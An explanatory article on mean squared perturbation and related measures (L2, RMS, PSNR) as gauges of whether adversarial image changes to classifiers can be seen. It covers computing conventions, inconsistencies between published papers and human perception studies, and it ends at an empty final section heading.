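# Mean squared perturbation as a measure of whether an adversarial image change can be seen

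## Adversarial images and the claim that the change cannot be seen

An adversarial image is a picture altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output for it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The paper shows photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled correctly until small changes to the pixel values made it label them "ostrich". To a person, the altered pictures looked like the originals. People who make adversarial images usually claim that nobody can see the change, and they often support the claim with a number computed from the pixels. A common choice is the mean squared perturbation, the average of the squared changes in pixel value.

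A computer stores a colour picture as an array of numbers with a height, a width and three colour channels (red, green and blue). Each number gives the brightness of one colour at one point, usually as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide these numbers by 255 to put them between 0 and 1. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Each pixel has three values, so the number of pixels changed can differ from the number of values changed.

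The clean image, x, is the picture before any tampering. The perturbation, δ, is an array of the same shape as x that holds the change to each value, positive for an increase and negative for a decrease. Adding the two gives the adversarial image, x′ = x + δ. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) formally defines x′ as adversarial if the model f gives the two images different labels, f(x′) ≠ f(x). In a typical case from *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), the classifier VGG-19 labels a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence, but picks a wrong category after a perturbation that changes no value by more than 4 steps out of 255.

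A model that changes its answer has not necessarily made a mistake, since the first answer may have been wrong or the altered picture may now show something else. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists two stricter versions of that definition: the new answer must be wrong for the altered picture, or it must be wrong for the original one. The paper adds that the versions nearly coincide for an accurate model if the perturbation is too small to change the true label. The definition therefore already depends on what people see in the picture, even without a requirement that the change go unnoticed.

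### Why it matters whether people see the change

A model's error on an altered image shows a weakness only if people still read the image as they did before the change. If someone edits a handwritten 3 until everyone reads it as an 8, for example, a model that answers "8" is right.

The other, practical reason is that a person who notices the tampering can act on it. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give the example of an airport guard who recognises that a traveller is in disguise and can detain them, whatever the face-recognition system's output. *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss* (2021) makes the same point about images and adds that statistical tests, as well as human inspectors, may stop a visible attack.

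In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a product or system where an attacker's altered input would have to be indistinguishable to people from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the video visibly, because viewers want the match and will tolerate the cropping. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less visible change may help an attacker, who can deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone notices, but they think it is seldom required.

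That seems a strong objection to treating invisibility as the central security question, but it doesn't affect the question of how to measure visibility. Anyone who writes that people cannot see a change is making a factual claim about people, which is true or false whether or not any attacker needs the change to be invisible.

### What "imperceptible" can mean

The factual claim is slippery, because writers use one word for at least three different things.

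The weakest claim is that people still recognise the content. The boxing pirate example depends only on this. Sharif and colleagues tested this claim with 399 online participants. Separate groups saw the clean and the altered versions of small pictures and chose one of ten labels for each. Disagreement between the groups about what a picture showed meant that the two versions were definitely dissimilar, while agreement meant only that they were probably similar. The design is sensible for its purpose, but a participant could label a picture correctly and still think it looked terrible.

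A stronger claim is that people do not notice the change. A viewer who sees the adversarial image without the original finds nothing odd. The closest category in Gilmer and colleagues' taxonomy is the "non-suspicious input", which is broader because the attacker may build the input from scratch as long as it looks real. They give the example of guards at an entrance who do not know every banned person's face but watch for anything strange. A disguise gets past these guards if it looks like an ordinary, mostly uncovered face.

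The strongest claim is that people cannot tell the original and altered images apart even side by side. Gilmer and colleagues call this an "indistinguishable perturbation", a term they chose to stress the comparison with the original. An ABX test, which Sharif and colleagues mention, can check this claim. A viewer sees image A, image B and then X, a copy of one of them, and has to say which one X matches. If viewers do no better than guessing over many trials, the images are indistinguishable for those viewers under those conditions.

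Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* that people notice small changes in a normal-sized image well before they would put it in a different category. So a study in which everyone still labels an altered image "cat" does not show that they failed to see the change. Similarly, people may not remark on faint grain in a single image but find it obvious once the clean image is next to it, so a test with single images does not show that the grain cannot be seen.

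Whether someone can distinguish an image from its original also depends, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, on how much time the person has and whether they are motivated to find a difference. "Imperceptible" is therefore most useful when it means that people do not notice the change at a stated image size, with a stated viewing time and stated instructions. Few papers give these conditions. Some now make a weaker claim instead, which is also honest. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a perturbation that people can perceive on close inspection in a minority of pictures, so it describes the perturbation as small and within a stated budget and does not claim that it is invisible.

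Machado and colleagues use the term "indistinguishable perturbations" only for changes that people cannot see and that fail to fool the model. The term can mislead readers, because they call a change "optimal" if people cannot see it and it does fool the model.

### Measuring the size of a change

Testing people is slow and nobody has a formula for human vision, so most researchers measure the perturbation itself, using one of a family of quantities called Lp norms. A picture with four grey pixels, one value each, is enough to show how these norms work.

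| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial image | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Perturbation | +0.03 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |

**L0** is the number of values that changed:

L0 = number of i with δᵢ ≠ 0

In the example it is 2. It would still be 2 if both pixels had gone from black to white.

**L2** is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images if each is a point in a space with one axis per value:

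L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

In the example, the L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. It depends on both the number of changes and their size, and squaring gives larger changes extra weight.

**L-infinity** is the largest single change, regardless of sign:

L∞ = max |δᵢ|

In the example it is 0.04, and it would stay at 0.04 if the other three pixels had moved by 0.04 as well.

The general formula for an Lp norm is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where δᵢ is the change to the i-th value in the image. Setting p to 2 gives L2. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the limit is L-infinity. L0 is called a norm but isn't one, because it counts the changed values, and that count stays the same when the perturbation doubles.

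Descriptions of L0 often do not distinguish clearly between pixels and values. Sharif and colleagues describe it as the number of pixels that differ, but they give its maximum for a 32 by 32 colour picture as 3,072 (32 × 32 × 3), which is the number of values. When values are counted, recolouring one pixel can add three to L0.

The mean squared perturbation is the square of the L2 length divided by the number of values, which in the example is 0.0025 / 4 = 0.000625. The division makes pictures of different sizes comparable. On the 0 to 1 scale, the greatest possible L2 distance is about 55 for a 32 by 32 colour picture and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour picture, whereas the mean squared perturbation is at most 1 for both.

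None of these quantities involves a human observer. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which presents attacks for all three norms, states that no distance metric perfectly measures what people find similar. Sharif and colleagues found that a small norm does not guarantee that people will find two images similar.

### How researchers use the number, and what they call it

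Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label and looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 length that would produce it while keeping every value between 0 and 1. For a picture of a given size, this is the same as minimising the mean squared perturbation, because a shorter perturbation also has a smaller mean square. They could not solve the problem exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the model's loss for the chosen label, and searched for a weight that produced the label. They found small changes this way but did not prove that they were the smallest possible. Over 64 AlexNet examples, the average "distortion" was 0.006508. For its experiments on handwritten digits, their paper defines distortion as the square root of the mean squared perturbation on the 0 to 1 scale. If the same definition holds for the photographs, the typical change was about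 1.7 steps out of 255. For the digits, the average distortion needed to bring accuracy down to zero was much larger, between 0.058 and 0.14 depending on the model.

Mean squared perturbation can also serve as a limit on the attacker. Under the usual rules, which Gilmer and colleagues found in well over fifty papers, an attacker receives a clean image and may apply any perturbation whose norm stays below a bound ε. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues discuss a theorem about adversarial images within an L2 distance ε of the clean one, and restate the bound as a mean squared error γ = ε²/n, where n is the number of values. The restatement is useful because a fixed ε allows less change per value at higher resolutions. With ε = 1, the mean squared perturbation can reach 0.00008 in a 64 by 64 colour picture but only 0.000002 in a 400 by 400 one, about 39 times less.

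A stated perturbation limit, ε, does not always constrain an attack. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues generated attacked images for training their more robust models, they deliberately set ε to 1,000, and they explain this choice. The greatest L2 distance between any two of their largest pictures is about 693, so no perturbation could reach the limit, and the attack stopped once the model erred. Readers should therefore check whether the perturbations in a paper reached the stated ε. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, the limit was an L-infinity of 8/255, and the largest recorded change was exactly 8/255 for every combination of model and dataset.

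Recent papers most often report the mean squared perturbation, or its root, after the attack has finished, and use a different measure to limit the attack itself. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) limits perturbations to an L-infinity of 16/255, or 0.063. Under the heading "imperceptibility", it then reports a "normalized" L2, which is the L2 length divided by the square root of the number of pixels. If that number counts all colour values, as the paper's other figures suggest, the result is the root of the mean squared perturbation. The paper's own method scored 0.036, and the methods it was compared with scored between 0.040 and 0.095. A root mean square can never be larger than the largest single change, so AdvDiffVLM, the method at 0.095, cannot have stayed within 0.063 on every picture. However, these figures are calculated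 only from pixel values and don't measure whether people can see the changes.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-imaging models, likewise imposes an L-infinity limit and reports L2 afterwards. It treats L2 as a measure of the perturbation's strength and uses separate image-quality scores to measure its effect on how the image looks, which is the better way to label the columns. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report the mean squared perturbation itself as MSE₉₀, the smallest value at which the attack succeeds on at least 90% of the pictures. MSE₉₀ describes how much change a model withstands, and they don't use it to judge whether the change can be seen.

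Papers name these measures inconsistently. "Distortion" means the square root of the mean squared perturbation in Szegedy and colleagues, but the mean without the root in Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. The same perturbation could therefore have a distortion of 0.0065 in one paper and 0.00004 in the other. The most common label for the version without the root is "MSE", for mean squared error. *Foolbox* (2017), which describes a software library for testing models, uses "mean squared distance" for the same quantity, calculated after rescaling the values by their allowed range. "Normalised L2" usually means the version with the root. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes plain L2 as "root-mean-square" distance, although the two differ by a factor of √n.

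"Mean squared perturbation norm" is not a standard name for any of these measures. It is also slightly inaccurate, because doubling a perturbation doubles its norm but quadruples its mean square. Readers have to check the formula or ask the author to find out whether the figure is an average of squares or the square root of that average.

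## Computing the mean squared perturbation

For a clean image x and an adversarial image x′ with n values each, the mean squared perturbation is

MSE = (1/n) × [(x′₁ − x₁)² + (x′₂ − x₂)² + … + (x′ₙ − xₙ)²]

The calculation takes one line of code. When a figure is wrong or can't be compared with others, the cause is usually an earlier decision about which two images to use, what scale to put the pixel values on, or what to count as n.

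### Which two images to compare

The two images must have the same height, width and channel order, and each pair of values must describe the same point in the picture. A one-pixel shift, or a swap of red and blue in one image, can produce a large mean square unrelated to the attack. Running the clean image through every processing step except the attack and comparing the result with the original should give a mean square of zero. If it doesn't, a step such as cropping, resizing or compression is adding to the figure.

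The pixel values should be floating-point numbers before the subtraction. Unsigned 8-bit integers cannot hold negative numbers, so software that subtracts them directly may compute 100 − 103 as 253.

The adversarial image should be the file that someone would give to the model, which can differ from the attack's raw output because of clipping and rounding. Clipping keeps values within the allowed range. If the maximum is 1 and an attack adds 0.03 to a value of 0.99, the real change is 0.01. If a tenth of the values in an overexposed photograph are already 1, an attack that tries to brighten every value by the same amount can't increase that tenth, so the raw perturbation overstates the mean square by at least 11%.

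Rounding matters most for very small perturbations. Attack software usually works with real numbers, but common PNG and JPEG files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) argue that an attacker who wants to publish an adversarial image has to store its values as bytes. They add that most papers leave this step out, although some attacks now make changes so small that rounding affects them a lot.

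Suppose a clean value is 100 and the attack raises it by 0.4. Rounding to the nearest whole number removes the change, but it would turn an increase of 0.6 into an increase of 1. Truncation drops the fraction, so an increase of 0.9 disappears, but a decrease of 0.1 turns 100 into 99. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that rounding can even restore the model's correct answer. The model's output and the mean square should therefore both be computed from the rounded image. The same paper notes that some authors do not mention whether they rounded.

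Some reported mean squared perturbations have square roots far below one step. The smallest MSE₉₀ that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report is 4.94 × 10⁻⁸, for 400 by 400 pictures and a classifier built on CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI. Its square root is about 0.06 of a step. For an 8-bit file to have a mean square that low, at most about one value in 300 can change. If the attack spread the same amount of change evenly over the picture, rounding to the nearest step would erase it.

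Resizing an image can also change the mean squared perturbation. The CLIP classifier resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. Suppose a model halves a picture's height and width by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. A uniform brightening keeps the same mean square. If the changes are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the mean square falls to about a quarter. A checkerboard of +8 and −8 steps averages to zero. People see the file, not the resized array inside the model, so claims about visibility should be based on measurements of the file at the size people view it.

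### Scale, count and root

Suppose an attack moves every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by exactly 8 steps out of 255, some up and some down, without any clipping. On the 0 to 1 scale, each squared change is (8/255)² = 0.00098. All the squares are equal, so the mean is also 0.00098, and its root, the RMS, is 8/255, or 0.0314. Other conventions give very different numbers for the same picture:

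| Scale | n counts | MSE | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | values | 0.00098 | 0.0314 |
| 0 to 1 | pixels | 0.00295 | 0.0543 |
| −1 to 1 | values | 0.00394 | 0.0627 |
| 0 to 255 | values | 64 | 8 |
| 0 to 255 | pixels | 192 | 13.9 |

Moving from the 0 to 1 scale to the 0 to 255 scale multiplies each change by 255, and therefore the mean square by 255², or 65,025. Some models take inputs on a −1 to 1 scale. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021) gives the width of the pixel range as 2 for the classifier InceptionV3 but 255 for ResNet50 and VGG19, so a program that measures images after converting them to each model's input scale can report different numbers for identical files.

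*Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) also uses InceptionV3 with its standard preprocessing and sets the limit ε for one attack at 0.05. That limit is about 6 steps out of 255 if it applies on the −1 to 1 scale and about 13 if it applies on the 0 to 1 scale.

An RMS above 1 can't be on the 0 to 1 scale. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (2021) stops attacks at an RMS of 15, which must be on the 0 to 255 scale and equals 0.059 on the 0 to 1 scale. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports RMS values as high as 86.56, or 0.34 on the 0 to 1 scale. Smaller values could be on either scale. For example, an RMS of 0.5 could mean half the full range if pixels run from 0 to 1, or half the difference between adjacent pixel values if they run from 0 to 255.

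Dividing by the number of pixels instead of the number of values triples the mean squared perturbation of a colour picture and multiplies the RMS by 1.73. Zhang and colleagues define n as the number of pixels times the number of channels. This convention is better because it gives the average change per stored number. A definition that uses the word "pixel" may still count values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call the items in their sum pixels, although their n is three times the number of pixels. For greyscale pictures the two counts are equal, since each pixel has one value.

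In the example on the 0 to 1 scale, the root mean square (RMS) is 0.0314 and the mean square is 0.00098, a difference of a factor of about 32. The RMS is larger than the mean square on that scale, but on the 0 to 255 scale it is smaller whenever it exceeds one step.

A paper can settle most of this in two or three sentences. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) states that it computes all its image measures at 224 by 224 pixels and gives the scale for several of them. One evaluation uses a scale of 0 to 1 for PSNR, −1 to 1 for a learned measure called LPIPS, and 0 to 255 for a comparison of whole datasets. Without those sentences, readers would probably assume one scale applied throughout.

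### Why the mean square is not a norm

A norm has to meet three conditions. It is zero only when nothing has changed. Scaling a change by some factor multiplies its norm by the factor's absolute value. The norm of two changes combined is never more than the sum of their separate norms, which is called the triangle inequality.

The mean square meets only the first condition. Doubling every change quadruples it. Brightening every value by 0.1 gives a mean square of 0.01. Doing this twice changes each value by 0.2 and gives a mean square of 0.04, which is twice the sum of the mean squares of the two separate changes. The RMS of the combined change is 0.2, which equals the sum of the two separate RMS values. RMS meets all three conditions because it is the L2 length divided by √n, which is constant for pictures of a given size.

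Rounding to the nearest step moves each value by at most half a step, so the rounding error has an RMS of at most half a step. By the triangle inequality, rounding changes the perturbation's RMS by no more than that. The change is at most about 6% for a perturbation with an RMS of 8 steps, which hardly matters, but it could be 50% for one with an RMS of one step. The same bound doesn't hold for the mean square.

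### Converting to L2 and PSNR

The conversion to L2 follows from the definitions:

L2 = √(n × MSE) = √n × RMS

In the 8-step example, n is 150,528 and its square root is about 388, so L2 is 388 × 0.0314, or about 12.2. The same 8-step change in a 32 by 32 colour picture has an L2 of 1.7, because n is smaller.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the mean square on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

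PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can have, 1 or 255 depending on the scale. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Engineers mostly use PSNR to judge compressed images, but it is useful here because it does not depend on the scale. Changing the scale multiplies MAX² and the mean square by the same factor. In the example, 10 × log₁₀(1 / 0.00098) and 10 × log₁₀(65,025 / 64) both give about 30.1 dB.

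Doubling every change lowers PSNR by about 6 dB, and a tenfold increase in the mean squared perturbation lowers it by exactly 10 dB. Changing every value by one step gives a PSNR of 48.1 dB. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, one step in one value, gives 99.9 dB. Identical images have an infinite PSNR because the formula divides by zero.

Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, write PSNR directly in terms of L2:

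PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(3wh × MAX² / L2²)

Here w and h are the width and height, so 3wh is n for a colour picture. Warnecke and Rieck's attack alters a picture with a small image filter, and they compare filters at a PSNR of about 20 or 30. A PSNR of 20 means an RMS of 0.1, or 25.5 steps out of 255, and a PSNR of 30 means 0.032, or about 8 steps. What a viewer sees at either level depends on the picture. The filters are only approximately matched, with one reaching 19.9 and another 20.3. Warnecke and Rieck mention that this slightly favours the first. Converted from PSNR, its mean square is about 10% larger.

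PSNR doesn't remove every ambiguity. For a colour picture, dividing the total squared change by the number of pixels instead of the number of values lowers PSNR by 4.8 dB. Setting MAX to 255 when the values run from 0 to 1 raises it by 48.1 dB, enough to make a severe change look negligible. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* prints the formula with N in place of the mean square and calls N "noise energy", although "energy" in signal processing usually means a sum, not an average. For its 299 by 299 colour pictures, the two readings differ by 54 dB, and the reader has to infer which is meant. N is probably the average, because with a sum even an 8-step change would have a PSNR of about −24 dB.

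Some papers treat PSNR as separate evidence from L2. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) declines to report RMS or any Lp distance because its attack uses different norms for different pixels, while each of those measures applies a single norm to the whole image. It does report PSNR, which is calculated from the same mean square as RMS. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* also presents PSNR and L2 as measuring different things. For a single picture of known size, either number can be calculated from the other, so a low mean square, a low L2 and a high PSNR together count as one piece of evidence.

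All these figures are for a single pair of images. The value for each pair is worth keeping, since an average over a test set can hide a few badly altered pictures. The average also depends on which pairs are included. Tran and colleagues include only pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it. If the model already misclassifies a picture, an attack can "succeed" without changing it, and every such picture would lower the average mean square and make the average PSNR infinite.

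### How the early definitions differ

Szegedy and colleagues used the square root of the mean squared perturbation. Their formula is unambiguous for MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, because n is 784 whether one counts pixels or values. Their average distortions of 0.058 to 0.14 for the digits correspond to mean squares of 0.0034 to 0.02.

The figure of 0.0065 for AlexNet is less certain because the photographs are in colour, so n could count either pixels or the individual colour values in each pixel. The RMS per value is 1.7 steps if n counts values, but about 1 step if n counts pixels, as the wording of the MNIST definition would suggest.

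In another passage, Szegedy and colleagues print an L2 norm, but their description fits only if it means RMS. To strengthen some perturbations, they divide each by this norm and multiply by 0.1, which they say raises the distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1. With a true L2 norm, the new perturbation would have a length of 0.1 and an RMS of 0.1/28, or 0.0036, so the step would weaken it.

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, largely followed the same procedure, but they printed the distortion formula without the root. Three of their MNIST networks have the same layer sizes as networks in the earlier paper:

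| Network | Szegedy and colleagues (RMS) | Gu and Rigazio (as printed) | Root of the printed figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.058 | 0.084 | 0.29 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.29 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.31 |

Gu and Rigazio's figures seem much more likely to be root mean squares than mean squares, though this is an inference. If they were mean squares, the attack would have needed an RMS of about 0.3, several times what Szegedy and colleagues needed for similar networks. If they are already roots, the two sets of results are close. The remaining gap may be because Gu and Rigazio used one weight for the size of the perturbation across a whole dataset, whereas Szegedy and colleagues searched for a weight for each image.

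If 0.058 and 0.084 are both root mean squares, the newer networks withstood about twice as much mean squared change. A reader who trusts the printed formula would take 0.084 as a mean square, compare it with the square of 0.058, which is 0.0034, and conclude that the newer networks withstood 25 times as much.

The missing root also affects how good Gu and Rigazio's defence looks. Their training method raised the average distortion for the smallest network from 0.084 to 0.107, an increase of 27%. If these figures are root mean squares, the mean square rose by 62%, but if they are mean squares, the RMS rose by only 13%.

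Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke several published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They reported the size of each attack's change as an L2 distance, which they describe as "total root-mean-square distortion normalized by the total number of pixels". This could mean the ordinary RMS, which already includes a division by n before the root, or the L2 length divided by n.

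Their summary table gives 0.005 for two defences, but the two entries make sense only if they report different measures. The first defence is for MNIST digits, where an RMS of 0.005 would be less than a tenth of the smallest average that Szegedy and colleagues found. If 0.005 is instead L2 divided by n, the L2 is 3.9 and the RMS is 0.14, which is within the range they found. The second defence is for photographs, which InceptionV3 receives at 299 by 299 pixels. If 0.005 were L2 divided by the number of pixels, the RMS would be about 0.86, close to swapping black and white throughout the picture, so 0.005 must be another measure, most likely the RMS.

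For the photographs, the text of the paper gives a third number for the same perturbation, an RMS of 0.05, which is ten times the figure in the table. It also gives a "normalized" L2 of 0.01. If "normalized" means divided by the length of the clean image, 0.01 and 0.05 cannot both be right, because the clean image would need an RMS of 5 on a scale that ends at 1. A clean image with a more typical RMS of 0.5 would give a perturbation RMS of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which matches the table. So 0.05 is probably a typo for 0.005, though only the original images or code could confirm it. The difference is large enough to reverse a comparison. A new attack with an RMS of 0.03 would seem weaker than the one by Athalye and colleagues if theirs were 0.05, but six times as strong if theirs were 0.005.

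## What a low value says about visibility

Only experiments with viewers can show whether people notice a change with a given mean squared perturbation. In one experiment, ranking adversarial images by PSNR gave almost the same order as viewers did. In another, however, viewers noticed some changes long before others with a far larger mean square. Both results are credible because the experiments varied different things.

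### Ranking noise of a similar kind

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, ran the experiment most favourable to the measure. They cropped twelve photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, to 299 by 299 pixels. They then attacked the classifier InceptionV3 with six methods at five strengths each, which gave 360 adversarial images. All six methods use the model's internals to calculate which way to change the pixel values, and they usually produce dense perturbations, which change nearly every pixel slightly.

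Eighteen people viewed the images in a laboratory, sitting about seven picture heights from the screen. Each adversarial image appeared to the right of its original, and the viewers knew which was which. They rated the change from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The design therefore tests the strongest kind of claim, that people cannot tell the two images apart side by side.

Fezza and colleagues compared the average ratings with eighteen measures. One of their tests was rank correlation, which is 1 (or −1) if a measure puts the images in exactly the viewers' order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They also fitted a curve from each measure to the ratings and calculated the ordinary linear correlation. Six of the eighteen measures did as follows, with signs ignored:

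| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| L-infinity | 0.645 | 0.517 |

PSNR and L2 must have the same rank correlation, 0.958, because for images of the same size one always falls as the other rises. The mean squared perturbation isn't in the list, but its rank correlation would also be 0.958. The linear correlations differ only because PSNR is logarithmic and the fitted curve suits a logarithmic scale better.

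The paper concludes that Lp norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible an adversarial perturbation is, and it recommends fifteen image-quality measures instead. This is harsher than its results justify. L-infinity did come last, but L2 tied for second out of eighteen on rank correlation, behind only MAD, and even on linear correlation it beat seven of the recommended measures. The paper credits the success of those measures to features modelled on human vision, but one of them, PSNR, has no such features.

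The 0.958 is less impressive than it looks, though, because the perturbations covered such a wide range. With the simplest of the six attacks, the largest setting was 200 times the smallest, a difference of about 46 dB before clipping. A measure gets a high correlation on such a set just by separating faint noise from heavy noise. Similarly, age predicts height very well among people aged 1 to 20 but hardly at all among people aged 25 to 40. To tell whether a particular faint perturbation is visible, the measure needs to work in a narrow band near the point where people start to notice, and a correlation over the full range neither tests that nor locates the point.

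### Equal mean squares, unequal visibility

The measure is likely to fail when visibility depends on where the changes are, whether they are increases or decreases, or what the clean image looks like, because the formula accounts for none of these. For example, shuffling a perturbation's values around the picture doesn't change its mean square.

Suppose every value in a photograph changes by 8 steps out of 255. If all the changes are increases, the photograph becomes slightly lighter. If half are increases and half are decreases, in random order, it becomes grainy. If they alternate in vertical bands, it has stripes. Without clipping, all three versions have a PSNR of 30.1 dB. Visibility also depends on the clean image. The same grain is easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel, because textured areas hide changes that would show in flat ones, an effect called contrast masking.

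Fezza and colleagues make this objection more generally. Citing a 2009 article by Zhou Wang and Alan Bovik on mean squared error, they argue that measures that compare images pixel by pixel ignore the spatial relationships between pixels, treat every change as equally important and don't account for how human vision works.

Sharif and colleagues tested the objection in 2018 with 100 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour pictures in ten categories. They made two adversarial versions of each picture, both at an L2 distance of 6 from the original, so every altered picture had the same RMS of 0.108 and PSNR of about 19.3 dB. One version started from an image with high structural similarity to the original, and the other from an image with low structural similarity. They measured this similarity with SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows.

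| Pictures shown | Participants | Correct labels | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 25 | 93% | 4.31 |
| Altered, structure preserved | 38 | 89% | 4.37 |
| Altered, structure not preserved | 36 | 57% | 2.97 |

The difference between 93% and 89% was not statistically significant, but the drop to 57% was. Both altered sets had the same mean square, so it can't explain any of the gap between 89% and 57%. A parallel experiment held L-infinity at 0.1 and found a similar gap, with 79% correct labels in one set and 36% in the other. That is weaker evidence about the mean square, because two perturbations with the same largest change can have different mean squares.

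The budget in the L2 experiment was an RMS of 0.108, or nearly 28 steps out of 255. That is more than three times the RMS of the 8-step example, and too large to expect the change to be invisible. Sharif and colleagues accept that people might be impossible to fool at lower limits, though they add that attacks might then fail against models as well. They also stress that they have not shown that earlier adversarial images are visible. People who labeled the images correctly may still have noticed the noise. The experiment proves that two changes with the same mean square can look very different, but not how often that happens with faint perturbations.

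### The point at which people start to notice

Sen and colleagues filled much of that gap in 2019 by looking for the smallest change people notice. Their 68 online participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat at 299 by 299 pixels and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step. They stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original, and they could step back to check. Some trials contained a sudden, obvious change, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed one, which left 42 participants.

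Each photograph had ten perturbations. Two came from standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). The researchers designed the other eight, which moved a chosen set of values towards mid-grey by equal amounts. If the mean square tracked visibility, people would notice every perturbation of a given photograph at about the same PSNR. Converting some of the median results to PSNR gives a different picture:

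| Photograph | Perturbation | Change per altered value when noticed, in steps | PSNR when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | All values | 9.5 | 28.6 dB |
| Panda | FGSM | about 4 | 36.1 dB |
| Panda | Central square, 101 by 101 pixels | 6 | 42.0 dB |
| Panda | 288 scattered red values | 57.5 | 42.6 dB |
| Panda | 96 scattered pixels, all three colours | 31 | 48.0 dB |
| Macaw | All values | 8.5 | 29.5 dB |
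| Macaw | PGD | about 2 (RMS) | 42.0 dB |
| Cat | Central square, 101 by 101 pixels | 12 | 36.0 dB |
| Cat | 288 scattered red values | 62 | 42.0 dB |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 | 46.5 dB |

For the panda image alone, the PSNR at which people noticed a change varied by more than 19 dB, so the mean squared perturbation varied about 87-fold.

The cleanest comparison is between the two cat perturbations that each alter 288 red values, one around the eyes and the other scattered. They alter the same number of values, so they have the same mean square at any given step size. At 45 steps, both have a PSNR of about 44.8 dB, and a typical participant would by then have noticed the change around the eyes but not the scattered one, presumably because people look at an animal's eyes.

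In the panda picture, people noticed a change to the central square at 6 steps but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. A typical viewer therefore notices a 7-step change to the square, but extending that change to the rest of the picture makes it harder to see, even though the mean square rises almost ninefold. Sen and colleagues suspect that the black-and-white panda makes the square's edge stand out, which a change to the whole picture doesn't have.

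The study used only three photographs, and the participants had just seen the clean version, so these thresholds are not universal. But the comparisons between perturbations hold the photograph, viewers and procedure constant.

The same researchers later turned the results into a single score in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). For each photograph, they divided the largest distance at which people noticed a change by the smallest. A perfect measure would score 1. L2 scored 143 for the panda, 96 for the macaw and 90 for the cat.

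Those scores probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary attacks. Judging by the numbers, the smallest distance in each case came from changing one red value in one pixel. In about half of those trials, participants gave up without seeing anything, and the scores above leave them out. For the five panda perturbations in the table, the same ratio is about 9, which is still much too large for L2 to stand in for visibility across different kinds of change.

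Researchers had mostly not checked whether pixel norms match human perception. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. Of the 27, about a fifth assumed the match without evidence, half used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

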